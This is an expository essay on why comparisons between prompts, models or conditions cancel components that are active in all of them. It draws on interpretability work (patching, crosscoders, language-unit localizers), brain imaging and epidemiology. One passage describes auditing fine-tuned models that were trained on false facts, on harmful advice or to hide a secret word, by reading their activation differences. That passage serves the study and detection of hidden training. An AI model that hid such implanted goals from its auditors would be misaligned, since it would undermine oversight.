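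landmark: [(5 − 3) + (3 − 3)] / 2 = 1

task: [(5 − 3) + (3 − 3)] / 2 = 1

interaction: (5 − 3) − (3 − 3) = 2

The gate, g, can be found by measuring how the task affects activations. The original comparison measured only the effect of the landmark, which is 0 for g. The interaction between task and landmark is also 0 in g's activation, so a researcher who ranked components by interaction would still miss it. The output does have a nonzero interaction, which shows that something controls how much the landmark matters but doesn't identify the component.

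Patching can identify the gate. Copying g from "The Colosseum is made of" into "The Colosseum is in the city of" lowers y from 5 to 3. The same patch between the two Louvre prompts leaves y at 3, because there is no signal for the gate to scale. A component that added 1 whenever the prompt asked for a city would lower y by 1 in both cases, so comparing the two patches distinguishes a gate from an additive component.

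Component b is still missing from all three effects. It contributes 3 units to the four outputs' average of 3.5, and a factorial analysis doesn't attribute that average to anything. The task comparison also picks up every component that responds to the different wording, whether or not it helps the model name a city.

### Induction heads that depend on the second prompt

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use a two-by-two design in which one factor is whether a component has its clean or its corrupted activation, and the other is whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt:

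interaction = y(both clean) − y(only the component clean) − y(only the rest clean) + y(both corrupted)

They prove that this interaction is zero if the component has the same activation on both prompts. With the Louvre city prompt as the corrupted prompt, the interaction for g is 5 − 3 − 5 + 3 = 0. If the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is made of", both g and s change, and the interaction is 5 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 2. Patching g from the corrupted run into the clean one then has an effect of 2, although patching it in the other direction still has no effect.

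Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the circuit for indirect objects. They used three-name sentences as the corrupted prompts. Patching from corrupted to clean ranked all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads among the top 26 heads in the model. Patching from clean to corrupted left out eight of them. These heads help detect a repeated name, which the three-name sentences lack.

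If the corrupted prompt instead swaps the two names, both prompts contain a repeated name. Patching would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, even though one of them ranks second with three-name sentences. A rank below 26 doesn't prove that a head is constant, but the choice of corrupted prompt determines whether a search would keep it.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter a sentence from this task and what each helps to trace:

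| Change | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Replace names but keep the grammatical structure | Where the model represents the names |
| Switch which person gives and which receives | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Remove the repetition of a name | That a name is repeated at all |
| Change all the names | All the relevant components |

They recommend small changes when exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit, so that everything the circuit is supposed to respond to varies. But "all the relevant components" is an overstatement for the last row, because the sentence ends where a name should follow in every version, so a component that makes the model predict some name could have the same activation throughout.

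### Truth and self-belief

A single contrast can also combine two factors that usually occur together. Researchers often look for a model's representation of truth by subtracting its average activation on wrong answers from its average on correct ones. But models tend to believe their correct answers, so the difference may represent belief rather than truth.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, and then judged whether their own answers were correct. Lu kept only confident judgements and sorted the answers into four groups:

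| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

With each letter standing for a group's average activation, the two main effects are:

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

These add up to A − D, the contrast between correct answers that the model endorses and wrong ones it rejects. That contrast can't separate the two effects, so Lu tested it on groups B and C, where they conflict. After the early layers, wrong answers that the model endorsed usually scored higher on the contrast than correct ones the model rejected.

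Lu then estimated the two directions on one subject and tested them on the other. The self-judgement direction ranked self-judgement better than chance in every model, and the correctness direction ranked correctness worse than chance. Comparing A with B reveals the model's endorsement, which would largely have cancelled if a study had compared only A with C, because both groups share it. The directions are differences in average activations within a selected set of answers, and these differences don't show how the directions affect the model's output.

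Some recent studies measure interactions directly. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests many facts under several tasks and splits the variance in the probability of the right answer into effects of the fact, the task and their interaction. The interaction accounts for 21 to 23 percent of the variance in post-trained models, so how well a model can use a fact depends partly on the task.

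*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) looks for such dependence in attention heads. The researchers kept a set of facts about a graph fixed and changed the task. The same heads took part, but their influence on later components changed. The researchers then predicted the effects of an intervention, using a separate model of the heads' influence for each condition. Compared with using the average of the two models, this reduced the squared error by 53.6 percent in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0 percent in Qwen3-14B. The small network has the same property in a simpler form, since patching s moves the output by 2 when the prompt is a request for a city and by 0 when it isn't.

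### A trace on every prompt

Some components are active on every prompt a researcher could reasonably add, so the comparison has to be with another model. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to a model's activation on all text. On two prompts with original activations h₁ and h₂, the comparisons give:

between prompts: (h₁ + c) − (h₂ + c) = h₁ − h₂

between models: (h₁ + c) − h₁ = c

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found traces resembling c in 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Six played a game of hiding a secret word, and one had learned to like cats from training on number sequences.

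The researchers translated the average differences at the middle layer into tokens, partly by inserting the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. At the most informative of the first five positions, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. The researchers also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began writing about "cat coffee".

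An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to guess what each model had learned. A second language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| Information available to the agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
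| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents for a model share a subject, so the model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. In all three models, predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse. In two of them, predictions on ordinary text improved, as overfitting would imply. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but similar replacements along unrelated directions also made them worse.

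Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. The method is therefore good at exposing a constant that narrow training added, but much less informative about ordinary fine-tuning.

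Comparing two prompts within the fine-tuned model would cancel at least part of the trace. If both prompts start with the same token, the difference at that token is exactly zero, as it is for a massive activation. At later positions, the study reports only averages, so the trace may still vary from text to text, and a comparison between prompts could detect that variation.

### Dictionaries for two models

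An average difference gives one vector per position, but fine-tuning may change many things that occur on different texts. Crosscoders try to separate them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on the activations of two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it reconstructs both:

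original activation ≈ sum of fⱼ·dⱼ(original) + bias(original)

chat activation ≈ sum of fⱼ·dⱼ(chat) + bias(chat)

Each latent j has a single activation fⱼ for both models but a separate vector dⱼ for each. If a latent's vector for one model has a length near zero, the latent contributes only to the other model, and researchers label it exclusive to that other model. If the lengths are similar, they label it shared. The usual score puts the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

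score = ½ × [1 + (chat length − original length) / larger length]

Minder and colleagues count latents above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as exclusive to the original model, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

### Shared latents with the wrong label

Minder and colleagues found that many latents labeled chat-only represent something the original model also has. The cause was the L1 penalty that the first crosscoders used to keep latents sparse. For each latent, this penalty is fⱼ multiplied by the sum of the two vectors' lengths, and it can produce the wrong label in two ways.

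In the first, the penalty removes a weak contribution. Suppose a latent's activation is 1 and its ideal vector has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the original. If the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length, minimizing the squared error plus the penalty shortens each vector by 0.2, or to 0 if it is shorter than that. The lengths become 0.8 and 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

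In the second, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. A single shared latent with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. A chat-only latent and an original-only latent, each with a vector of length 1, have a combined penalty of f + f = 2f when both are active. Because the penalties are equal, training does not favor the shared latent. The researchers found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents whose vectors pointed in the same direction.

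They devised a check called latent scaling. It finds the multiple of a latent's chat vector that best explains the original model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They could tell which of the two errors had occurred by applying the check separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it leaves out.

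In Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents labelled chat-only, and most of them failed the check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents across each batch of text. Splitting a concept between two latents therefore takes two of these limited places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed the check.

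The new labels also better predicted the latents' effects on the output. The researchers added the chat vectors of selected latents to the original model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how closely the predictions matched those of the full chat model. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents by the length score. The top half closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

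All the latents together closed only 59 percent of the gap over full responses, so the dictionary misses much of what distinguishes the two models. The study covers small models at their middle layers and leaves the shared latents largely unexamined.

### What comparisons of models still leave out

Later work found that crosscoders can make the opposite error and miss real differences. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this happens because only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and training favors frequent shared features, which reduce the reconstruction error most. A small change from narrow fine-tuning contributes little to that error.

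Their version reserves 80 percent of the latents for differences and trains these to predict the difference between the two models' activations. The shared latents can't contribute to that prediction. Across ten narrowly fine-tuned models, the method found latents that could change the fine-tuned behaviour, and the researchers report results comparable to those from reading average activation differences. Such a search is useful for studying fine-tuning, but it excludes shared latents by design.

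A crosscoder's biases can absorb a constant, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so the crosscoder could represent c as the difference between the two models' biases. A researcher who inspected only the exclusive latents would then miss c, even though subtracting one model's average activations from the other's would reveal it.

The label "shared" can also hide differences in direction, because it depends only on the lengths of a latent's two vectors. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found latents labeled as shared whose vectors pointed in opposite directions in the two models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the angle between the vectors and their relative length to sort shared latents into those that training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected. Like name mover heads, these latents have shared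 activity but varying content, though here the content varies between models.

Conversely, an exclusive latent needn't represent a new ability. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a representation and the concept behind it. Some of its exclusive features were also unstable, such as one about American exceptionalism that appeared in four of five training runs.

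Dictionary size can also affect the result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simulation of a puzzling result in which exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. The simulation reproduced this with 1,024 latents for 700 underlying factors, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 factors. Part of the apparent difference between two models can therefore come from a dictionary that is too small.

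### The shared components of each new comparison

The cake-baking model and its original can both write English, presumably using mostly the same components, so comparing them cancels those components out. Comparing either one with a model that hasn't learned English might reveal them, except for any that the model without English also has.

Adding prompts has a similar limit. A design that crosses two-level factors needs 4 conditions for two factors, 8 for three and 1,024 for ten. A component that is constant across all 1,024 still doesn't affect any of the differences between them. In the four-prompt example, b would appear in a difference only if the researcher found a prompt that changed its value. No such prompt exists for a component such as the massive activation at a fixed first token.

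Ablation avoids this problem by creating the missing condition, a second network that differs from the first only in b. But the researcher has to choose b, or a group that contains it, before making the comparison.

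## How did brain imaging meet the same problem?

Brain imaging researchers met the problem of shared activity decades before interpretability researchers did. Imaging researchers can rarely switch off part of a healthy person's brain to see what stops working, so they depend on comparisons between conditions. They have since found ways to recover some regions that simple subtraction misses, but they still miss any region whose activity is the same in every condition.

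### Subtracting reaction times

*Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) traces the method to Franciscus Donders (1818–1889), who compared simple reaction times with choice reaction times. In a simple task, a person might press a button whenever a light comes on. In a choice task, the person might press one button for a red light and another for a green one. Suppose the simple task takes 220 milliseconds and the choice task takes 300. By Donders's reasoning, choosing takes the extra 80. Both times also include seeing the light and moving a finger, so the subtraction removes the time those steps take.

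Imaging researchers apply the same logic to brain activity and call it cognitive subtraction. Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure blood flow with a radioactive tracer, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. Both are indirect measures of how active a region is. Researchers scan people during a task and a control task, then subtract one scan from the other, region by region. If they compare looking at faces with looking at houses, regions that detect edges disappear from the result when they are equally active in both tasks.

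Psychologists can lose important information by subtracting one condition from another. Tests of self-control often compare trials that require a person to hold back a response with trials that don't. *Task-General Efficiency of Evidence Accumulation as a Computationally Defined Neurocognitive Trait* argues that performance on both may depend mainly on how efficiently the person gathers evidence about what to do. In one imaging study, estimates of this efficiency from the two kinds of trial correlated at 0.73, so subtracting one score from the other would remove much of the difference between people. In a large sample, subtracted scores were almost unrelated across tasks and didn't predict how people rated their own self-control. The shared efficiency did correlate with self-regulation, though only at 0.18.

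### When one process changes another

Subtraction also assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding a mental process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. If having to choose a button also made people look at the light more carefully, the extra 80 milliseconds would include the additional time spent looking. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes pure insertion as the primary assumption behind the early subtraction studies.

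Friston and colleagues rejected the assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They recommended factorial designs, like the earlier one with four prompts, because these can test whether one process affects another. Their example was naming objects, which requires both recognising the object and retrieving the sound of its name. Suppose a region in the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower part of the temporal lobe, has these levels of activity:

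| | No name to retrieve | Name to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| No object to recognise | 10 | 10 |
| Object to recognise | 12 | 16 |

In this invented example, retrieving a name has no effect when there is no object (10 − 10 = 0) but adds 4 when there is one (16 − 12 = 4). Friston and colleagues found this kind of interaction in inferotemporal regions, where name retrieval strongly changed the response to objects but didn't activate the regions by itself. A subtraction that tested retrieval without objects would have missed these regions' involvement, much as a comparison of two landmarks misses the gate in a network.

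As with the four prompts, none of these effects accounts for the activity that every cell shares, here 10 units. We can write a region's activity as:

control task: a

experimental task: a + b + c

Here b is the effect of the added process, and c is the change it causes in the processes already present. Pure insertion assumes c is zero. A simple subtraction gives b + c, and a factorial design can separate the two. But both designs cancel a, even if pure insertion is true. Friston and colleagues solved the problem of interpreting differences, which is separate from detecting activity that doesn't differ.

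### What several subtractions have in common

A region that several tasks share should be easier to find by looking for similarities. Price and Friston (1997) proposed a way to do this in *Cognitive Conjunction*. Their method subtracts a baseline from each task and keeps the regions that are active in all the differences. They illustrated it with people naming words, objects, letters and colours. Whatever people named, the study found activation in the left frontal operculum, towards the back of the left temporal lobe's underside, in the left thalamus and in the middle of the cerebellum.

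Conjunction analysis finds some shared components. Subtracting one naming task from another would largely cancel the activity of a region involved in all four kinds of naming, but that activity remains if each baseline requires no naming. The method also makes the choice of baseline less critical. If the baseline for objects fails to control for some visual process, that process will probably be absent from the difference for letters or colours, so the conjunction excludes it.

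However, the method combines differences, so a region that is equally active in each task and its baseline still scores zero. Compare two hypothetical regions across the four pairs:

| Region | Activity in each naming task | Activity in each baseline | The four differences | In the conjunction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieves names | 14 | 10 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Yes |
| Keeps the person attentive | 14 | 14 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |

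Both regions are active in all four naming tasks, and people may need both regions to do the tasks. But the conjunction requires a region to be more active in the tasks than in the baselines. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

Researchers also disagreed about the statistics. In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) take a conjunction to mean that every task activates the region. An earlier test compared the weakest effect with what chance would produce if no task activated the region, so a significant result shows only that at least one task does. With two independent tasks, the test can reach an overall significance level of 0.05 when each task's p-value is about 0.22, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. With four tasks, each p-value can be as high as 0.47. A list of regions shared by several tasks can therefore include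 some that only one task activates. It can also omit shared regions that the baselines activate too.

### Rest as a baseline

Many researchers used rest as a baseline because it involves no task. They asked people to lie still in the scanner and treated the resulting brain activity as zero. But people at rest think, remember and talk to themselves, so rest shares processes with the tasks that researchers want to study.

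Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, tested this in fMRI studies of memory. They compared rest with several other baselines, using both long blocks of one condition and rapid sequences of individual trials. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is important for memory, was substantially higher during rest than during the other baselines.

The result of a subtraction depends on the baseline, even when activity during the memory task stays the same. Suppose a region's activity is 10 during an undemanding task and 12 during a memory task. Subtracting the undemanding task gives a difference of 2. If activity at rest is also 12, subtracting rest gives 0, and the region seems to have no role in memory. If activity at rest is 13, the result is −1, and remembering seems to reduce the region's activity.

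Newman, Twieg and Carpenter (2001), in *Baseline conditions and subtractive logic in neuroimaging*, made the same kind of comparison for speech. They scanned eight people distinguishing speech sounds, and compared that task with rest, with monitoring tones and with passive listening. They suggest that some imaging studies disagree because they used different baselines. Two laboratories with different baselines could measure the same activity during the task but publish different maps.

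The question matters to surgeons, who use language scans before brain operations to decide what to avoid cutting. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* warns that people use language during rest, which makes language regions harder to detect when rest is the baseline. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* also raises the opposite concern. Rest doesn't require the sensory and motor work of the language task, so subtracting rest leaves regions in the result that aren't specific to language, and both errors can occur in the same scan.

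### The default mode network

Researchers who used rest as a baseline also discovered that some regions became less active whenever people began a task. *Searching for a baseline* (2001) calls these decreases "mysterious" and notes that they didn't depend on which task people performed.

*Task-evoked deactivations* credits Shulman and colleagues with drawing wide attention to the decreases in 1997. They found that a range of tasks reduced blood flow in the same regions, including the precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, the inferior parietal lobe and the medial prefrontal cortex. In 2001, Raichle and colleagues proposed that this pattern reflects a default mode of brain function, in which ongoing activity decreases when a person pursues a goal. Researchers now call these regions the default mode network.

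Comparing one task with another would have hidden most of this. Suppose a region has an activity of 14 at rest, 10 during reading and 10 during arithmetic. Reading minus arithmetic is 0, but either task minus rest is −4. The region responds the same way to both tasks, so it appears only when researchers add a condition that isn't a task. They also have to look for decreases, because a search for activated regions would miss it.

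Raichle and colleagues wanted a definition of baseline that didn't depend on subtracting a second condition. They used PET to measure the oxygen extraction fraction, the share of the oxygen delivered by the blood that the tissue uses. *Evaluation of Functional Connectivity in the Brain Using Positron Emission Tomography* explains that this fraction falls when a region becomes more active, because blood flow increases more than oxygen use, and rises when the region becomes less active. Raichle and colleagues could therefore look for regions whose fraction differed from the brain's average during rest. This method compares regions within one condition instead of comparing two conditions. It can identify a region that is unusual at rest, but it would miss a process that affects the whole brain equally, because no region would stand out.

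Subtraction removes a lot of brain activity, at least as measured by energy use. According to *From Anomalies to Essential Scientific Revolution?*, activity evoked by tasks and stimuli accounts for no more than 5 percent of the brain's energy consumption. Most of the rest continues in every condition. But energy use doesn't measure importance, or how much of this continuing activity a particular task needs.

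The meaning of the decreases is also unsettled. *Task-evoked deactivations* reviews recordings in which the electrical activity of local groups of cells fell along with the scanner signal, which suggests that the cells were doing less. But recordings from single cells show increases as well as decreases. This uncertainty doesn't arise with language models, because researchers can read the activations directly.

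### Small responses almost everywhere

Much of the activity that a subtraction leaves out does change between conditions. In 2012, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues reported responses to simple tasks across most of the brain after averaging a large number of scans. Averaging reduces random noise, so smaller responses become detectable.

*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* reports a similar result, based on a test for signals that repeated once a minute (0.0167 cycles per second) that did not assume a particular response shape. The selected regions showed such a signal in every task but not at rest. Nearly all brain regions responded significantly, including some not expected to be involved in the task. The strongest responses were still in the expected places, such as the occipital lobe for visual tasks.

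These regions resemble the component in the small network that falls from 2 to 1.9, in that a strict threshold misses them but more data recovers them. A region with perfectly constant activity would have no signal at one cycle per minute, however many scans the researchers averaged. The result also makes the threshold harder to interpret, because a map of everything that responds would cover nearly the whole brain and do little to identify the regions the task requires.

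### Seen and unseen

Research on consciousness often uses a subtraction in which the stimulus stays the same and only the person's awareness of it differs. An experimenter might show a word so briefly that people see it on about half the trials, then compare their brain activity on seen and unseen trials. Another method shows a different picture to each eye, and the person's perception alternates between them although neither picture changes. Researchers use both designs to look for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies a conscious experience.

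Everyone in these experiments is awake throughout, so the brainstem systems that keep them awake are active on both seen and unseen trials, and the subtraction largely removes their activity. But severe damage to these systems can cause a coma, in which a person would see nothing on any trial. The comparison can help explain why someone saw a word rather than missed it, but not what lets them be conscious of anything.

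To study brain activity that stays constant between seen and unseen trials, researchers need a condition in which the person is unconscious, such as general anaesthesia or dreamless sleep. That activity may then vary, but so will attention, memory and responses to the surroundings, which makes it difficult to tell which differences matter for consciousness itself. Some anaesthetised or sleeping people also dream, so unresponsiveness doesn't prove that a person is unconscious.

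### Language units in language models

Interpretability researchers have borrowed the brain scanner's comparisons directly. Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a localizer, a short standard experiment that contrasts reading sentences with reading strings of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same experiment on language models:

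1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 invented words.
2. Record every entry of the residual stream after each layer, at the final token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 of these units.
3. For each unit, compare its average activation on the two kinds of text with a t-test, which divides the difference by a measure of how much the activations vary.
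4. Select the units with the highest positive scores, up to 1 percent of the total.
5. Ablate those units and test the model on three language benchmarks. As a control, ablate the same number of units drawn at random from the others.

The average scores on the three benchmarks include:

| Model | Intact | Without the top 1% of language units | Without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
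| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Average of all ten models | 73.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The selected units matter. Removing just 0.125 percent of units lowered the ten-model average to 61, while removing the same number at random left it at 73. When 1 percent were removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the removed units were random.

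The contrast can't select a unit whose average activation is the same on sentences and invented words. Such a unit might track position in the text, since both conditions have the same length, or add a constant that later layers need. It might also represent the topic of each sentence, if its activation varied between sentences but happened to have the same average as on invented words. The method also excludes units more active on invented words, because it keeps only positive scores.

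The random control hints that some of the excluded units matter. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5 percent lowered performance by less than one point, but removing a random 1 percent lowered it by more than nine. These figures average three random draws, so one draw may have included a unit essential to everything the model does. Any such unit would be outside the selected language units, because the draws excluded those. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't examine the drop, and they describe the role of the non-selective units as unclear.

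A nearly constant unit can still get a high score, because even a tiny difference can produce a high t-value if it is consistent. Suppose a unit's activation averages 1,277 on sentences and 1,272 on invented words, with a standard deviation of 14.6 in each condition. With 240 examples of each, its t-value is about 3.8. Setting the unit to zero would remove the full activation of about 1,277, although the unit was selected for a difference of 5. The damage might come almost entirely from losing the activation common to both conditions, so it wouldn't show that the model needed the unit specifically for language.

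### Hard sums and false beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other human brain networks, with mixed results. One network responds more to demanding problems than to easy ones, so they compared sums such as 151 + 192 with sums such as 7 + 15. The other helps people reason about what others believe, so they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record.

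In Phi-3.5-Mini, ablating the 1 percent of units most selective for hard sums over easy ones lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 40.3 to 32.1 percent, while ablating random units left it at 41.6 percent. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 48.8 to 39.8 percent without the selected units and to 39.4 percent without random ones, so the contrast had no advantage over chance in that model. Both hard and easy sums require the model to recognise a sum and add, so any unit that does this equally for both would cancel out in the contrast.

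Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Setting the top-ranked units to zero harmed performance no more than setting random units to zero. On the mathematics benchmark, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did the most harm. Zeroing units selective for hard sums also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than zeroing the units selected for that reasoning.

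These results are evidence against the localizers, but not direct evidence about shared units. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active during the task, but their formula ranks units by the difference between conditions. The bottom units are therefore those with the most consistently higher activity on easy sums. Units that are equally active in both conditions score near zero and fall in the middle of the ranking, where only the random selection would include them.

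Jamaa and colleagues suggest using several contrasts for each ability and keeping only the units that all of them select, which is conjunction analysis again. This could remove units that one set of stories selects by accident, but the method would still miss any unit that is equally active in both halves of every contrast.

### Two kinds of language neuron

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and makes a stronger claim about specialisation. The researchers used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task uses pairs of prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest attribution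 scores.

Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 percent of their selected neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from the alternative prompts and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks:

| Neurons selected for | Average loss on other tasks in the same domain | Average loss on tasks in other domains |
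|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Han and colleagues conclude that the four domains depend on largely distinct sets of neurons, as they do in the human brain. But they state that their method selects only neurons whose activations differ between the two prompts. A neuron that responds to requests for addition may have the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its score would be zero. If all 46 tasks relied on a group of neurons whose activations stayed constant within each pair, the method would not select that group for any task. The measured overlap between domains would then be lower than the true overlap.

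They argue that the pattern isn't an artefact of the contrasts, because GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separates language from reasoning but doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that the differences between the selected sets reflect what a model can do. It doesn't address the neurons missing from those sets, since the same formula would leave them out for both GPT-2 and the larger models. The researchers got similar results with averages or zeros as replacement values, but they still tested only the neurons they had selected.

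The two studies of language neurons reach almost opposite conclusions about which other abilities depend on those neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. When Han and colleagues disabled their language neurons, performance in other domains hardly changed, although most of those problems are also in words. The studies removed different kinds and numbers of units, which may explain part of the disagreement, and the contrasts they used probably explain much of the rest. Comparing sentences with invented words can select units that a model needs to read English at all, whereas comparing "the key" with "the keys" selects neurons that distinguish singular from plural and cancels whatever the model uses equally to read both.

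## What happens to universal causes in epidemiology, genetics, economics and debugging?

Comparisons in epidemiology, genetics, economics and debugging cancel any cause that acts equally on everything compared, as they do in brain imaging. Researchers in these fields usually have more ways around the problem than brain imagers do. Depending on the field, they can compare very different populations, add a known quantity to a sample, remove the suspected cause, or calculate the effect that the comparison cancels.

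### If everyone smoked

Epidemiologists often look for the causes of a disease by comparing groups of people. In a case-control study, they check whether people with the disease were exposed to something, such as tobacco smoke, more often than similar people without it. In a cohort study, they follow exposed and unexposed people and count how many in each group fall ill.

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagined a society in which everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Lung cancer patients would smoke as much as everyone else, so neither case-control nor cohort studies could connect smoking with the disease. The studies would show only what makes some smokers more susceptible than others, and researchers would conclude that lung cancer is genetic.

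Some invented lifetime risks show how a gene could get the credit:

| | Nobody smokes | Everyone smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gene variant | 0.1% | 2% |
| With the gene variant | 0.1% | 10% |

In the smoking society, people with the variant have five times the risk of people without it. But the variant does nothing in the society without smoking, and smoking accounts for at least 95 percent of the risk in both groups of smokers. Smoking corresponds to the gate g in the small network, and the variant to the signal s.

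Rose also gives a real example, from towns in the United Kingdom. Death rates from heart and circulatory disease were higher where the water was softer, with a correlation of −0.67 between hardness and mortality. Within Scotland there was no such relation, because nearly all the water there is soft. If soft water contributes to these deaths, which Rose considers only a possibility, a case-control study in Scotland could not have shown it.

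His remedy is to compare populations with each other, or one population at different times. Blood pressure varied about as much among middle-aged Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, but the whole range was higher in London. Researchers could fully explain why some civil servants have higher blood pressure than others and still not know why high blood pressure is common in London. Leonard Syme had taught a similar distinction, according to *Historical perspective*, and complained that most researchers asked only why one individual in a group gets sick and another doesn't.

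Comparing populations risks the ecological fallacy, which Marmot warns of in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. This is the assumption that a pattern across groups also holds for the individuals in them. A country with more smokers may have more lung cancer even if the smokers aren't the ones who get it. Countries also differ in diet, wealth and much else, any of which might explain the difference in cancer rates.

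A universal exposure is easier to identify as a cause if people receive different amounts of it. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* reprints figures that Doll and Hill published in 1950 on men who smoked. Of the 647 with lung cancer, 26 percent had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 14 percent of 622 smokers with other diseases. So a comparison limited to smokers could still have implicated cigarettes. In the terms used for networks, smoking was shared among these men but not constant, because they smoked different amounts.

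Even when an exposure varies, the share of individual differences it explains can be a poor guide to its importance. Marmot reports that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 percent of the variation in lung cancer mortality among British civil servants, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

By epidemiologists' usual definitions, an exposure can be a cause without explaining differences between people. *Educational note* quotes a 1957 definition by which an exposure is a cause if reducing it makes the disease less common. Smoking meets that definition in Rose's imagined society, although comparing people within that society could not reveal smoking's effect.

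### When every gene doubles

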